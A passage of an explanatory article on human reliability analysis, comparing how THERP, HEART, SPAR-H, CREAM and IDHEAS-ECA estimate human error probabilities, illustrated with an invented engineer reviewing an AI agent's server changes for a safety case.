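# Combining human error probability estimates into a single value for safety cases

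## Human error probabilities and their place in a safety case

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying how people can fail at a task and estimating how likely each failure is. Analysts first used it for nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and now also use it for oil installations, cars and air-traffic control. It produces human error probabilities (HEPs). An HEP is the probability that a person or team fails at a defined task, given one opportunity to perform it. Analysts put these probabilities into models of accidents, alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves, and companies use the results to argue to a regulator that a plant is safe enough to run. Developers of AI systems need the same kind of number when they rely on a person to catch the system's errors.

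### Failures divided by opportunities

In its simplest form the HEP is a fraction:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{number of failures}}{\text{number of opportunities to fail}}$$

Risktec (2022), a safety consultancy, gives this formula, and so does Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), a set of teaching slides. The result is between 0 and 1. According to the slides, it does not indicate the type or cause of the error.

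The denominator of a human error probability (HEP) is easy to get wrong. It should count only the opportunities to make that particular error. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes 10,000 server changes in a trial year, and an engineer must approve or reject each one (the figures are invented). Ten of the changes are harmful, and the engineer approves two of them. The probability of approving a harmful change is then 2/10, or 0.2. An analyst who divided by all 10,000 reviews would get 0.0002, which is a thousand times too low, because in the other 9,990 reviews there was no harmful change to miss. Those reviews are the denominator for a different error, rejecting a harmless change, which has its own HEP.

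The failure needs equally careful wording. Hanover College's *Error* defines an error as an action, or lack of action, that violates some tolerance limit of the system, and the definition implies nothing about the person. Somebody therefore has to set the limit. If the engineer approves a harmful change and reverses it four minutes later, that is a failure if the damage takes one minute, but perhaps not if it takes an hour. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, go further and treat error as partly a social judgement, since one person may find reasonable what another calls a failure. For example, two competent engineers might disagree about whether the same proposed change was harmful.

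Analysts attach each probability to a human failure event, a precisely stated failure that appears as an item in the accident model. For the server company, the event might be "the engineer approves a change that takes the payment service offline and does not reverse it within ten minutes".

An HEP also depends on the conditions in which a person works, which HRA practitioners call performance shaping factors. The same engineer will probably do better in the morning with three changes to read than at the end of a shift with three hundred. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, lists among these factors the order of the task steps, the number and roles of the people, and the equipment, procedures and training. There is no agreed list. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) reports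 that some methods use a single factor, such as the time available, and others use as many as 50. An HEP estimated under one set of conditions is therefore less reliable under others. When a company takes an HEP from a database, ONR expects it to justify that the conditions behind the data are similar enough to its own.

Failures and opportunities are also hard to count in practice. ONR advises caution about choosing HEPs from operating records alone, because those records may under-report failures. In the server example, a missed change is counted only if somebody later discovers that it was harmful. Opportunities are recorded even less well, and a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on deriving HEPs from plants' event reports included a separate worksheet for calculating the number of opportunities. Analysts have therefore relied on extrapolation and judgement. The field's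 founding handbook, which NRC issued in draft in 1980, describes most of its HEPs as "derived data". Some of these are extrapolations from related (sometimes only marginally related) measurements, and others are the authors' best judgement. A much newer NRC data report still includes expert judgement, alongside operating records, simulator data and experiments.

### From a probability to an accident rate

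Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a system will suffer a given accident by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to it. It uses event trees and fault trees. An event tree works forward from an initiating event, branching according to whether each safeguard works or fails, and each path ends in an outcome. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted outcome, using AND and OR gates to show which combinations of failures could produce it. Either diagram can include a task done by a person, and the human error probability (HEP) is the probability that the person fails at that task.

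Suppose the server company moves from its trial to full use and expects 40 harmful proposals a year. The event tree has one initiating event, "the agent proposes a harmful change", and one node, "the engineer rejects it", which fails with probability 0.2. The rate of harmful changes going live is

$$40 \text{ per year} \times 0.2 = 8 \text{ per year}$$

In a fault tree, the same two items would go under an AND gate because both must happen. If the analyst had used 0.0002, the answer would have been 0.008 a year, or one every 125 years. This would have counted the rarity of harmful changes twice, once in the rate of 40 and again in the HEP.

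Adding an automated test that misses one harmful change in ten reduces the rate to 0.8 a year, provided that the engineer and the test fail independently. But a change that looks harmless to the engineer may also be more likely to pass the test, or the engineer may read less carefully because the test exists. The degree to which one failure makes another more likely is called dependence. If the test misses half of the changes that the engineer has already missed, the rate is 4 a year. ONR expects analysts to look for over-reliance on automated protection, such as the engineer's less careful reading. Where a sequence relies on several human actions, it also expects them to replace the individual HEPs with conditional ones.

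An HEP of 0.2 is high for the field. According to Boring, HEPs usually range from 1 in 100,000 for highly reliable actions to 1 for certain failure, with skilled actions at around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. ONR directs its inspectors' attention to any single or combined HEP below 1 in 100,000.

### Claims that a person will act

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Annexe 5* describes the wider idea of an assurance case for AI as structured claims, arguments and evidence that give confidence that a system will have the properties it needs. For the server company, the top claim might be that the agent will cause no more than one harmful live change a year. Claims about the agent, the test and the engineer, each with its own evidence, would support the top claim.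 Safety cases are used in many industries, although Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little empirical evidence about their benefits.

A human-based safety claim is the part of the safety case that depends on somebody doing something, such as answering an alarm, following an operating rule or rejecting a harmful change. ONR considers such a claim substantiated when the company has shown with evidence that the action is feasible and sufficiently reliable. Under the principles ONR applies, a company may claim an operator's action only if the operator has enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault and suitable training. Existing facilities must also have written procedures and be able to assure compliance with them. A claim that relies on an engineer who gets twenty seconds per change and cannot see what the change does would fail on feasibility, which is checked before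 anyone calculates an HEP.

ONR does not require numbers in every safety case, and it does not accept them as a substitute for understanding the task. A company may show that it would meet its risk target even with every HEP set to 1, meaning that people fail every time. ONR still wants qualitative evidence about the significant tasks, partly because that result gives the company no reason to look for improvements it could reasonably make.

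*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) observes that partial automation of tasks such as clinical diagnosis and driving has often relied on human oversight as a central way of reducing risk. Human oversight of AI means people monitoring, reviewing, approving or stopping what an AI system does. The statement "a person reviews every output" describes a procedure but gives no number to use in a risk calculation. With a human error probability, a developer can argue that review brings the accident rate below a limit, or work out whether a second reviewer is worth the cost. An assessor can see how much of the argument depends on the reviewer.

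Adhikari and colleagues separate two uses of HRA. In the summative use, the HEP contributes to an overall failure probability that supports a decision such as licensing. In the formative use, analysts roughly rank the possible errors in order to improve the design. They think HRA is arguably most beneficial in the formative use, and they warn that overconfidence in the models carries over into the probabilities. A safety case with a numerical limit needs an accurate HEP, or at least one whose inaccuracy the analyst can bound, whereas a rough ranking does not.

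### The range around the number

Two missed changes out of ten give an estimated probability of 0.2, but the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.56. The width reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and more trials would narrow it.

A second kind of spread comes from variation in human performance, so running more trials does not remove it. The NRC's draft handbook stresses that operators differ from one another, and that the same operator can vary remarkably from day to day and from moment to moment. Suppose one engineer misses 5% of harmful changes, another misses 35%, and they share the reviews equally. The average miss rate is 20%, but the difference between the engineers would remain even if the company knew all of these figures exactly.

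It matters which kind of spread an analyst means, because the difference between the two engineers largely averages out over a year of 40 harmful changes, while a mistake about the average does not. If the true average is 0.5, the company should expect 20 harmful changes to go live instead of 8, and next year's forecast will be wrong in the same direction.

Analysts often describe the range with a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Uncertainty is then a factor above or below the median, so the true value is as likely to be more than five times the median as less than a fifth of it. This suits HEPs fairly well because they span several powers of ten and cannot fall below zero.

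A few terms go with the distribution. The 95th percentile is the value that the quantity has a 95% chance of falling below, and the 5th percentile is the corresponding low value. The median is the 50th percentile. The mean is the probability-weighted average. The error factor gives the width of the distribution:

$$\text{error factor} = \frac{\text{95th percentile}}{\text{median}} = \frac{\text{median}}{\text{5th percentile}}$$

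An HEP with a median of 0.02 and an error factor of 5 has a 5th percentile of 0.004 and a 95th percentile of 0.1, so the analyst is 90% sure that the true value lies between them. At 40 harmful changes a year, this range corresponds to between 0.16 and 4 going live. The mean is about 0.032, which is higher than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. Boring lists the pairing of a nominal HEP with an error factor among the features that later methods adopted from the 1983 handbook.

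A reader who sees only "0.02, error factor 5" cannot tell whether the analyst meant epistemic uncertainty, variation between people and occasions, or both. The lognormal also has no upper limit, so with a median of 0.3 and an error factor of 5, the 95th percentile is 1.5, which cannot be a probability. For a hard review task with a high HEP, the analyst has to cut the distribution off at 1 or choose one that ends there, such as the beta.

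### Several methods and one box to fill

Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in 1962. A decade later the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to Nuclear News (2021), he proposed using fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. The resulting Reactor Safety Study appeared in 1975 and included HEPs from the THERP team. The team published the full method in 1983 in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Regulators, the power industry and foreign institutes then sponsored their own methods, which were presented as competitors, according to Boring (2018) in *Overview of the 2017 Revision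 to IEEE Standard 1082*. The total number of methods seems uncertain. Boring gave 39 in his 2012 history and "over 60" in 2018, citing the same 2009 review both times, while Risktec mentions 35 tools, 17 of them potentially useful in major-hazard industries.

None of the established methods was built for a person reviewing an AI system's work. The NRC draft of the THERP handbook mainly covers calibration, maintenance and selected control-room tasks, and states that its authors had not studied the use of computer systems and video readouts. Later work has not closed this gap. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), written by the consultancy Frazer-Nash for ONR, found that companies typically still base their human-based safety claims on methods older than computer interfaces, and that these methods can perform poorly for such interfaces. That finding concerns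 operators reading plant data from a screen. I expect most analysts would agree that an engineer judging whether an AI agent's proposal is sound is doing something even less like the tasks behind the original numbers.

Analysts sometimes respond by mixing methods. Boring describes hybrid analyses that use one method for physical actions and another for decisions, and one of the most widely used software tools in the field is a collection of methods for this purpose. But analysts must still choose a method for each part of the task.

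Suppose three analysts apply three methods to the engineer's review and get 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2. At 40 harmful proposals a year, and leaving out the automated test, those values give 0.08, 0.8 and 8 harmful live changes a year. The company's limit is one, so the system would pass with either of the first two values and exceed the limit by a factor of eight with the third. The event tree has a single branch for the engineer, so whoever fills it in must pick one of the three values, take the worst or combine them, and in this case that choice determines whether the system goes into use.

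## How four methods put a number on one review task

The values 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 in the server company's example are invented, but published methods also give different values for this kind of review. Much of the difference comes from small choices the analyst makes, so this section follows each calculation step by step.

Suppose the company's agent makes its server changes by writing code. An engineer reviews each change using a written checklist, then approves or rejects it. The human failure event is "the engineer approves a code change that deserves rejection, given that the agent has presented one". Because the HEP is conditional on the agent presenting such a change, it doesn't depend on how rare harmful changes are. Approving a harmful change counts as a failure even if the engineer reverses it four minutes later. The engineer works under ordinary conditions, with the right training,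 enough rest, and the twenty minutes that such a review normally takes. The change is moderately hard to understand.

*Crosswalk of Human Reliability Methods for Offshore Oil Incidents* (Boring, Park and Ulrich, 2019) sorts the methods by how the analyst arrives at a number. The analyst may match the task to a scenario in a lookup table, follow a decision tree, multiply a standard error rate by performance shaping factors, or ask experts for the probability directly. THERP uses a lookup table and SPAR-H uses multipliers. HEART and the detailed version of CREAM use both.

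### THERP: finding the nearest table entry

A THERP analyst breaks the job into steps, draws them as a small event tree, and takes a nominal HEP for each step from the handbook that Sandia National Labs published for nuclear plants. The analyst then adjusts each value for conditions such as stress to get the "basic" HEP, and adjusts that for dependence on earlier steps to get the "conditional" HEP.

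An exercise in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), shows the level of detail. Students calculate the probability that operators fail to isolate a coolant leak by closing certain valves. A supervisor reads the procedure and an operator carries it out. The analyst assumes high stress at every step, because a radiation alarm has just gone off, and moderate dependence between the two people. Failing to diagnose the leak is a separate human failure event, and students have to draw another tree for it.

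The engineer's review needs only one step. The closest match in THERP is routine checking with written materials, from the table on checking for errors made by others. It has an HEP of 0.1 and an error factor of 5. If 0.1 is the median of a lognormal distribution, the 5th percentile is 0.02 and the 95th is 0.5. The conditions are ordinary, so the analyst leaves the value at 0.1.

The analyst exercises almost all of the judgement in choosing a row. The same table has 0.2 for a check without written materials and 0.01 for a check that actively involves the checker, such as by making a measurement. The rows span a factor of twenty before the analyst makes any adjustments. An engineer who only reads the code seems to belong in the 0.1 row, while one who also runs it on a test server could arguably belong in the 0.01 row.

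A harder problem is that the table was written for valves, switches and lists. Somebody checking a valve compares it with a known correct position, whereas the engineer has to work out what the code does and then decide whether that is acceptable. Boring and colleagues list little coverage of cognitive factors among THERP's weaknesses and note that its tables may not generalise beyond interactions specific to nuclear plants.

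Extending THERP to software at least has a precedent. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Introduction* describes a method that classifies software development errors as errors of diagnosis, omission (leaving something out) or commission (doing something wrong), then samples from probability distributions for combinations of them. It justifies using THERP on the grounds that THERP has guidance for closely related activities. This makes the use of THERP systematic, but it doesn't establish that programmers make such errors as often as plant operators do.

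### HEART: a generic task and its error-producing conditions

J. C. Williams introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the mid-1980s, and British analysts still use it widely. The analyst picks one description from a short list of generic tasks, each with its own error probability, and then looks for "error-producing conditions", which are HEART's version of performance shaping factors. Each condition has a maximum effect $E$, the factor by which it could multiply the error probability at its worst. The analyst judges what proportion $p$ of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1. The HEP is

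$$\text{HEP} = \text{generic value} \times \prod_i \left[(E_i - 1)\,p_i + 1\right]$$

Inexperience, for example, has a maximum effect of 3. If an analyst thinks that 0.4 of this effect applies, the multiplier is $(3-1)\times 0.4 + 1 = 1.8$.

Two of the generic tasks could describe the engineer's review. One is a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, with a value of 0.16 and a published range of 0.12 to 0.28. The other is a miscellaneous category for tasks that match none of the descriptions, with a value of 0.03 and a range of 0.008 to 0.11. The first seems the better fit, because reading unfamiliar code takes comprehension and skill, and the miscellaneous category is only for tasks that nothing else describes. The miscellaneous category could also apply, because none of the descriptions mentions judging work done by someone or something else. The choice changes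 the estimate by a factor of about five, and the two ranges don't overlap.

Under ordinary conditions the product contains no factors, and the HEP is 0.16. Suppose the agent is nearly always right and the engineer has come to underestimate the danger. HEART has a condition for misperceiving risk, with a maximum effect of 4. At a proportion of 0.4 the HEP rises to 0.35, and at 0.8 it rises to 0.54. It isn't obvious what evidence an analyst could use to choose the proportion.

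A common teaching example shows how much rides on these proportions. A plant operator has to isolate a bypass route, a task with a generic value of 0.003, and five conditions apply:

| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Technique opposite to the usual one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misperception of risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
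| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The product of the multipliers is about 90, which raises the HEP from 0.003 to 0.27. If a second analyst agreed about every condition but halved every proportion, the product would be about 18 and the HEP 0.055, about a fifth of the first analyst's value.

The formula can also produce a result above 1. If inexperience and misperception of risk both applied in full to the code review, the HEP would be $0.16 \times 3 \times 4 = 1.92$, and the analyst would have to cap it at 1.

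### SPAR-H: eight multipliers and a correction

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk HRA method (SPAR-H) divides tasks into two kinds. Diagnosis, which covers monitoring and decision-making, has a nominal HEP of 0.01, and action, such as operating equipment, has one of 0.001. On a worksheet, the analyst rates available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and the HEP is the nominal value multiplied by all eight.

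Reviewing code is mostly diagnosis. Kelly and Boring reproduce the worksheet, on which a moderately complex diagnosis has a multiplier of 2. With the other seven factors at 1, the HEP is

$$0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$$

When a failure involves both kinds of task, the analyst adds the two HEPs. Including the chance that the engineer presses the wrong button would therefore add 0.001, which makes almost no difference. Rating the change "highly complex" matters more, because that multiplier is 5 and raises the HEP to 0.05. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given change is moderately or highly complex.

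The rating for available time can distort the estimate far more. If a person has more than twice the nominal time for a diagnosis, and also more than thirty minutes, the multiplier is 0.01. Suppose the company gives its engineer until tomorrow to finish a twenty-minute review. An analyst who reads the worksheet literally could then assign an HEP of 0.0002, a hundred times lower. In a control room, spare time may let the crew see that the plant isn't responding as they expected. But an engineer with a spare day will probably still spend twenty minutes on the review, and waiting won't reveal anything new about the code.

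Multiplying eight factors can also push the HEP above 1. When three or more factors are adverse, meaning that their multipliers are greater than 1, the analyst has to use a different formula. If $N$ is the nominal HEP and $C$ is the product of the eight multipliers,

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N \times C}{N \times (C - 1) + 1}$$

This multiplies the odds of failure by $C$, while the simple version multiplies the probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99. With $C = 200$, the odds become 200 to 99, a probability of 0.67, whereas plain multiplication would give 2. The result stays below 1 however large $C$ gets.

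According to *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, the adjustment is meant to reduce double counting when factors share influences. For instance, poor training and high stress may partly be the same problem. But the formula does not account for which factors overlap, so it lowers the result by the same amount whether three problems are unrelated or are versions of one problem.

The switch at three factors can also make the calculated chance of failure fall when the task gets harder. Suppose the engineer has little experience (a multiplier of 10) and a poor display (another 10). With only two adverse factors, the analyst simply multiplies and gets an HEP of 1, or certain failure. If the change is also moderately complex, there are three adverse factors, so the correction applies and the HEP drops to 0.67. Applying the correction to two factors as well would remove the anomaly, because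 the first HEP would then be about 0.5, but the worksheet prescribes it only for three or more.

For the code review with only one adverse factor, the correction plays no part and the HEP remains 0.02.

### CREAM: an interval for each degree of control

Erik Hollnagel presented the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998. In its basic version the analyst looks mainly at the working environment and much less at the details of the task. The analyst rates nine "common performance conditions" and counts how many of them reduce reliability and how many improve it. Those two counts determine a control mode, which is the degree of control that a person or team has over the situation. Each mode has an interval of error probabilities, as Larouzee, Martin and Calmon (2023), in *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT*, set out:

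| Control mode | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Strategic | 0.00005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | 0.1 to 1 |

A person in the opportunistic mode does little planning and responds to whatever stands out. That is a fair description of a reviewer who skims a long change and stops at the lines that look strange. The interval runs from 0.01 to 0.5, and an analyst who needs one number can take the geometric midpoint:

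$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5} \approx 0.07$$

The arithmetic midpoint would be about 0.26. The geometric midpoint suits an interval that covers more than one power of ten, but it is the analyst's choice; CREAM itself provides only the interval.

The choice of mode is also open to question, because the ordinary conditions assumed for this review could justify the tactical mode, which has a geometric midpoint of 0.01. To reach the opportunistic mode, the analyst has to rate more of the conditions as harmful, perhaps because other work is waiting or because the review tool shows only the changed lines. The CREAM value of 0.07 is therefore based on worse working conditions than the SPAR-H value of 0.02.

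Larouzee and colleagues describe the basic version as an initial screening. They wanted a quantified probability, so they used the extended version, in which the analyst divides the task into parts and assigns each a likely type of cognitive failure with a nominal probability. They studied how people interpret radiographs (X-ray-like images) of welds in French nuclear plants. This task is closer to code review than most work in this literature, because a person has to notice a defect in something complicated. They spent two weeks observing at two plants, interviewed twenty people, held five focus groups, and divided the interpretation of a film into 31 sub-tasks.

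The study began with an inspection failure. Technicians had radiographed one weld three times, and five qualified people had interpreted the films a total of six times without recording a defect. The weld later leaked, and inspectors who re-examined the films found a 70 mm image of the flaw. The case shows that trained people with a written procedure can repeatedly miss the same visible defect. The researchers chose it because the inspections had failed, so it can't provide an error rate.

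The extended version would also have given a different answer for the code review, but it's hard to be sure which one because published values differ. The best match for an engineer who misjudges a change is "faulty diagnosis". Larouzee and colleagues give its nominal probability as 0.02, while other reproductions of Hollnagel's table have 0.2. Boring and colleagues correctly give SPAR-H's nominal value for diagnosis as 0.01 in their text, but give it as 0.001 in a table caption. A misplaced zero changes the result by a factor of ten, so anyone using these values in a real safety case should take them from the method's original tables.

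### Four values for one engineer

The last column of this table is the result of a different choice within the same method.

| Method | Analyst's choice | HEP | Harmful live changes a year | Alternative choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Routine check with written materials | 0.1 | 4 | 0.01, check with active participation |
| HEART | Complex task, no error-producing conditions | 0.16 | 6.4 | 0.03, miscellaneous task |
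| SPAR-H | Diagnosis, moderately complex | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.05, highly complex |
| CREAM | Opportunistic mode, geometric midpoint | 0.07 | 2.8 | 0.01, tactical mode |

The yearly figures assume 40 harmful proposals a year and leave out the automated test. The company's limit is one harmful live change a year, so only the SPAR-H value meets it. With the alternative choices, the THERP and CREAM values would meet the limit at 0.4 a year, HEART's 0.03 would narrowly miss it at 1.2, and the SPAR-H value would miss it at 2. Whether the system passes therefore depends on the analyst's choices as well as the method.

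The four methods are also not independent. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reports that SPAR-H's developers calibrated its two nominal values against THERP and a simplified version of THERP. The SPAR-H and THERP estimates still differ by a factor of five here, because the SPAR-H analyst starts from diagnosis in general and the THERP analyst from a particular kind of checking.

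### Different units of analysis

The four values may not be measurements of one quantity. Boring and Joe (2014) argue in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* that analysts using different methods may divide the same human failure event into parts at different levels of detail, so that each HEP refers to a different unit of work. In their view, the methods themselves don't necessarily produce different results for the same event.

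A THERP analyst usually estimates the error probability for a single step, such as reading a display or checking a valve. A HEART analyst estimates it for a whole task, described in a sentence. A SPAR-H analyst uses the human failure event as defined in the accident model, and in basic CREAM the probability interval depends more on the situation than on the task. These differences can go unnoticed when a review has one obvious step, but they appear once someone divides the review into parts.

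Suppose a SPAR-H analyst splits the review into understanding the code, understanding the server it will run on, and comparing the effect with the company's rules. Each part is a moderately complex diagnosis with an HEP of 0.02, and the review fails if any part does. If the parts fail independently, the HEP is $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 0.06. A second analyst notes that the engineer reads each change twice, and counts the readings as two independent chances to catch the problem. The review then fails only if both readings fail, so the HEP is $0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$. The engineer does the same thing in both analyses, but the results differ by a factor of about 150.

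A European benchmark exercise in the 1980s, often called the Ispra study, ran into this problem. In the first phase, teams identified and quantified their own human failure events, which differed so much that the results were hard to compare. The organisers then gave every team a more explicit definition of the event. The teams still modelled it in different ways, and those that divided it more finely got lower HEPs. Boring and Joe consider those values unrealistically low, because the teams had not properly accounted for dependence between the pieces. In the code review, an engineer who misunderstands a change on the first reading will probably misunderstand it on the second. For the third phase, the organisers imposed a common task breakdown and event tree.

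Imposing a breakdown makes the numbers comparable, but somebody still has to choose the breakdown, and Boring and Joe describe two ways to do it. Nuclear analysts usually work from the top down, starting with equipment that could fail and asking how a person could cause or allow the failure. Oil industry analysts more often work from the bottom up, starting with what people do and asking which mistakes matter. At the server company, a top-down analyst would start with "the payment service goes offline" and find the engineer's approval as one contributor. A bottom-up analyst watching the engineers work might discover that some approve changes in batches on Friday afternoons, which is a different failure and might need its own HEP.

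The top-down route has a known weakness that matters for reviews. It is easier to list the steps somebody might omit than to imagine everything they might do wrong. Boring and Joe write that the field has no widely accepted approach to errors of commission beyond slips and lapses, such as pressing the wrong button by accident. An engineer who approves a harmful change after careful thought has omitted no step and pressed the intended button. The mistake was in the engineer's reasoning, which the older methods handle least well.

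### Recovery and the meaning of the bounds

Recovery means that somebody notices an error and corrects it before it does harm. The four methods account for it at different points. THERP's table for checkers gives probabilities of failed recovery, because a checker's job is to catch errors that someone else has already made. The engineer's 0.1 is therefore used alongside a separate probability that the original work is wrong, which at the server company is the agent's error rate. An analyst can add further recovery steps to the THERP tree, such as a colleague who spots the mistake after approval.

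HEART's generic values already allow for some recovery. The generic task in the bypass example is restoring or shifting a system by following procedures "with some checking", so an analyst who starts from its value of 0.003 and adds credit for a checker could count the same check twice. SPAR-H's multiplication has no separate term for recovery. To include the engineer's four-minute reversal, an analyst would have to model it as another event or argue that one of the eight ratings already covers it.

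The ranges around the values are also hard to compare. THERP's error factor of 5 gives percentiles of a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.1 and a mean of about 0.16. SPAR-H's developers treat their result as a mean. The means of the two methods therefore differ by a factor of eight, rather than the factor of five between the printed values.

CREAM's interval for the opportunistic mode is a different sort of range, because Hollnagel assigned it to the control mode without specifying a distribution within it. To treat the geometric midpoint of 0.07 as a median, with an error factor of about 7, the analyst would have to assume that the true value follows a lognormal distribution and that the two ends are its 5th and 95th percentiles. The HEART range of 0.12 to 0.28 for complex tasks is much narrower, but it leaves out the analyst's doubt about whether "complex task" was the right category,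 and for this review that uncertainty is larger than the range itself.

### How IDHEAS-ECA combines conditions

The NRC's own staff have since developed a newer method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe. The analyst considers several ways in which a person's thinking or acting can fail, known as cognitive failure modes, and calculates an HEP for each. The HEP for the whole event is the probability that at least one of them occurs. For a single failure mode the formula is

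$$\text{HEP} = \left[1 - \prod_i (1 - b_i)\right] \times \left[1 + \sum_j (w_j - 1)\right] \times \frac{1}{R}$$

The first bracket covers three base factors: whether the necessary information is available and reliable, how complex the task is, and how familiar the scenario is. Each problem with these factors has its own error probability $b_i$, and the bracket is the chance that at least one problem causes a failure. The second bracket covers up to 17 other factors, each with a weight $w_j$, where a weight of 1 means no effect. $R$ is a recovery factor, so a value of 2 would halve the HEP.

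In an invented example, complexity gives the engineer an error probability of 0.01 and unfamiliarity gives 0.02. The first bracket is $1 - 0.99 \times 0.98$, or about 0.03. Two further conditions have weights of 2 and 3, so the second bracket is $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$, and without recovery the HEP is about 0.12. Multiplying the weights instead would make the second factor 6 and the HEP about 0.18.

The gap between adding and multiplying grows quickly with the number of conditions. HEART's bypass example had five multipliers with a product of about 90. With the same judgements about the plant, the additive rule in IDHEAS-ECA would combine them to about 10.5, giving an HEP of 0.03 instead of 0.27.

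The NRC commissioned Baweja and colleagues to find out whether the choice between the two rules rests on evidence. They reviewed the literature and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied HRA methods. The interviewees had no strong views on adding versus multiplying, and generally said that their own method's form, often multiplication, was a matter of historical convention. The papers that had examined the question directly seemed to favour adding, but nearly all of the developers believed that the factors influence one another, which could be a reason to multiply. None of the methods they discussed separated base factors from the rest as IDHEAS-ECA does, and Baweja and colleagues conclude that more data are needed to justify this distinction.

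IDHEAS-ECA has some advantages for the code review. Its three base factors are easy to recognise in the engineer's job, and its formula explicitly accounts for recovery. The NRC data behind the wider IDHEAS approach also include records from outside the nuclear industry. But an analyst would still have to decide which failure modes apply and which descriptions match the engineer's situation, so the problem of choosing a row in a table remains.

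### When a method fits a task

A method fits a task to the extent that its numbers refer to the failure defined in the human failure event, its factors can represent the conditions that mostly determine performance, and its data come from people doing similar enough work. Only a comparison with real performance can establish whether the method is also accurate.

By this definition, THERP's entry for checkers covers the same kind of failure as the code review, missing an error that is there to be found. The work is quite different, though, for the reasons already given about valves. An analyst who looked only at the table's name would notice only the similarity.

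HEART's complex-task category has nearly the opposite problem, because its description is too broad. It clearly fits code review, but it fits a surgeon's or an air-traffic controller's work equally well, and nobody would expect all three to fail at the same rate. Matching the description therefore gives little reason to believe that 0.16 is right for this engineer.

SPAR-H's factors only partly fit code review. Complexity, training and procedures all apply, but available time does not work in the way the multipliers assume, and none of the eight factors directly represents how far the engineer trusts the agent. The analyst could record trust under "work processes", but the worst rating there for a diagnosis has a multiplier of only 2. That would be too small if misplaced trust made the engineer ten times more likely to miss a harmful change. Boring and colleagues say that the multipliers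 have not been calibrated for non-nuclear work. They also say that CREAM, which covers cognitive factors better, tends to produce similar HEPs whatever is driving performance. If so, rating the engineer's conditions more carefully might not change the result much.

Analysts can improve the fit by rebuilding a method for a new industry. The Norwegian oil industry did this with Petro-HRA, which keeps SPAR-H's structure but revises its factors and multipliers. Its sponsors started from SPAR-H because other methods used in the industry had produced unreasonably high HEPs or had led different analysts to different answers. Disagreement between analysts is easy to check, but judging an HEP unreasonably high requires some idea of the right value, and there is not yet much experience of engineers reviewing an AI agent's code to base that on.

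The order of work matters for the same reason. The server company would like SPAR-H to be the best fit, because its value, 0.02, is the only one of the four that meets the company's limit. If the analyst writes down the failure, the conditions and the reasons for choosing a method before calculating anything, an assessor can at least tell that the analyst did not choose the method for its result.

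## How much the methods disagree and how well they predict

One imaginary analyst produced all four HEPs for the code review, and they differ by up to a factor of eight. A second analyst using the same methods might have produced different values, and the server company has no record of missed changes to compare either set with. Researchers in the nuclear industry have worked on both problems since the 1980s. They have asked several teams to analyze the same task, sometimes with the same method, and in the better studies they have compared the predictions with what operators did.

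### Fifteen teams at Ispra

Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the Ispra exercise, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). The teams analysed the systems that feed water to the steam generators of a German nuclear plant. One task was routine testing and maintenance with written procedures. In the other, the plant lost its outside power supply, and the operators had forty minutes to choose the right response before the steam generators ran critically low on water.

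*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews the results. Most teams used THERP or the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), in which experts rate the performance shaping factors and the analyst converts the ratings into a probability by comparison with reference tasks. One or two teams used each of the other methods, including HEART and a time-based method called Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR). For the later phases of the maintenance task, the organisers defined the events themselves and told every team to use THERP and SLIM.

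Even after the organisers removed differences in modelling, many HEPs were several orders of magnitude apart. HCR gave very different values from the other methods. THERP and SLIM agreed well, partly because some teams had used THERP values as SLIM's reference points. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either was accurate.

Teams using the same method disagreed too. In the last phase, the organisers fixed everything except the final calculation, and the event was a failure to notice that one port of a valve had not closed. The spread narrowed but remained considerable. Some teams used different THERP tables, and teams that used the same table often picked different rows. The same choice separated 0.1 from 0.01 in the code review. THERP was still the most consistent method across teams.

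Ispra could not show which team was right, because the organisers had no record of real operators doing these tasks. They also compared single values without error bounds, so some estimates that looked different may have had overlapping ranges.

### Kirwan's thirty tasks

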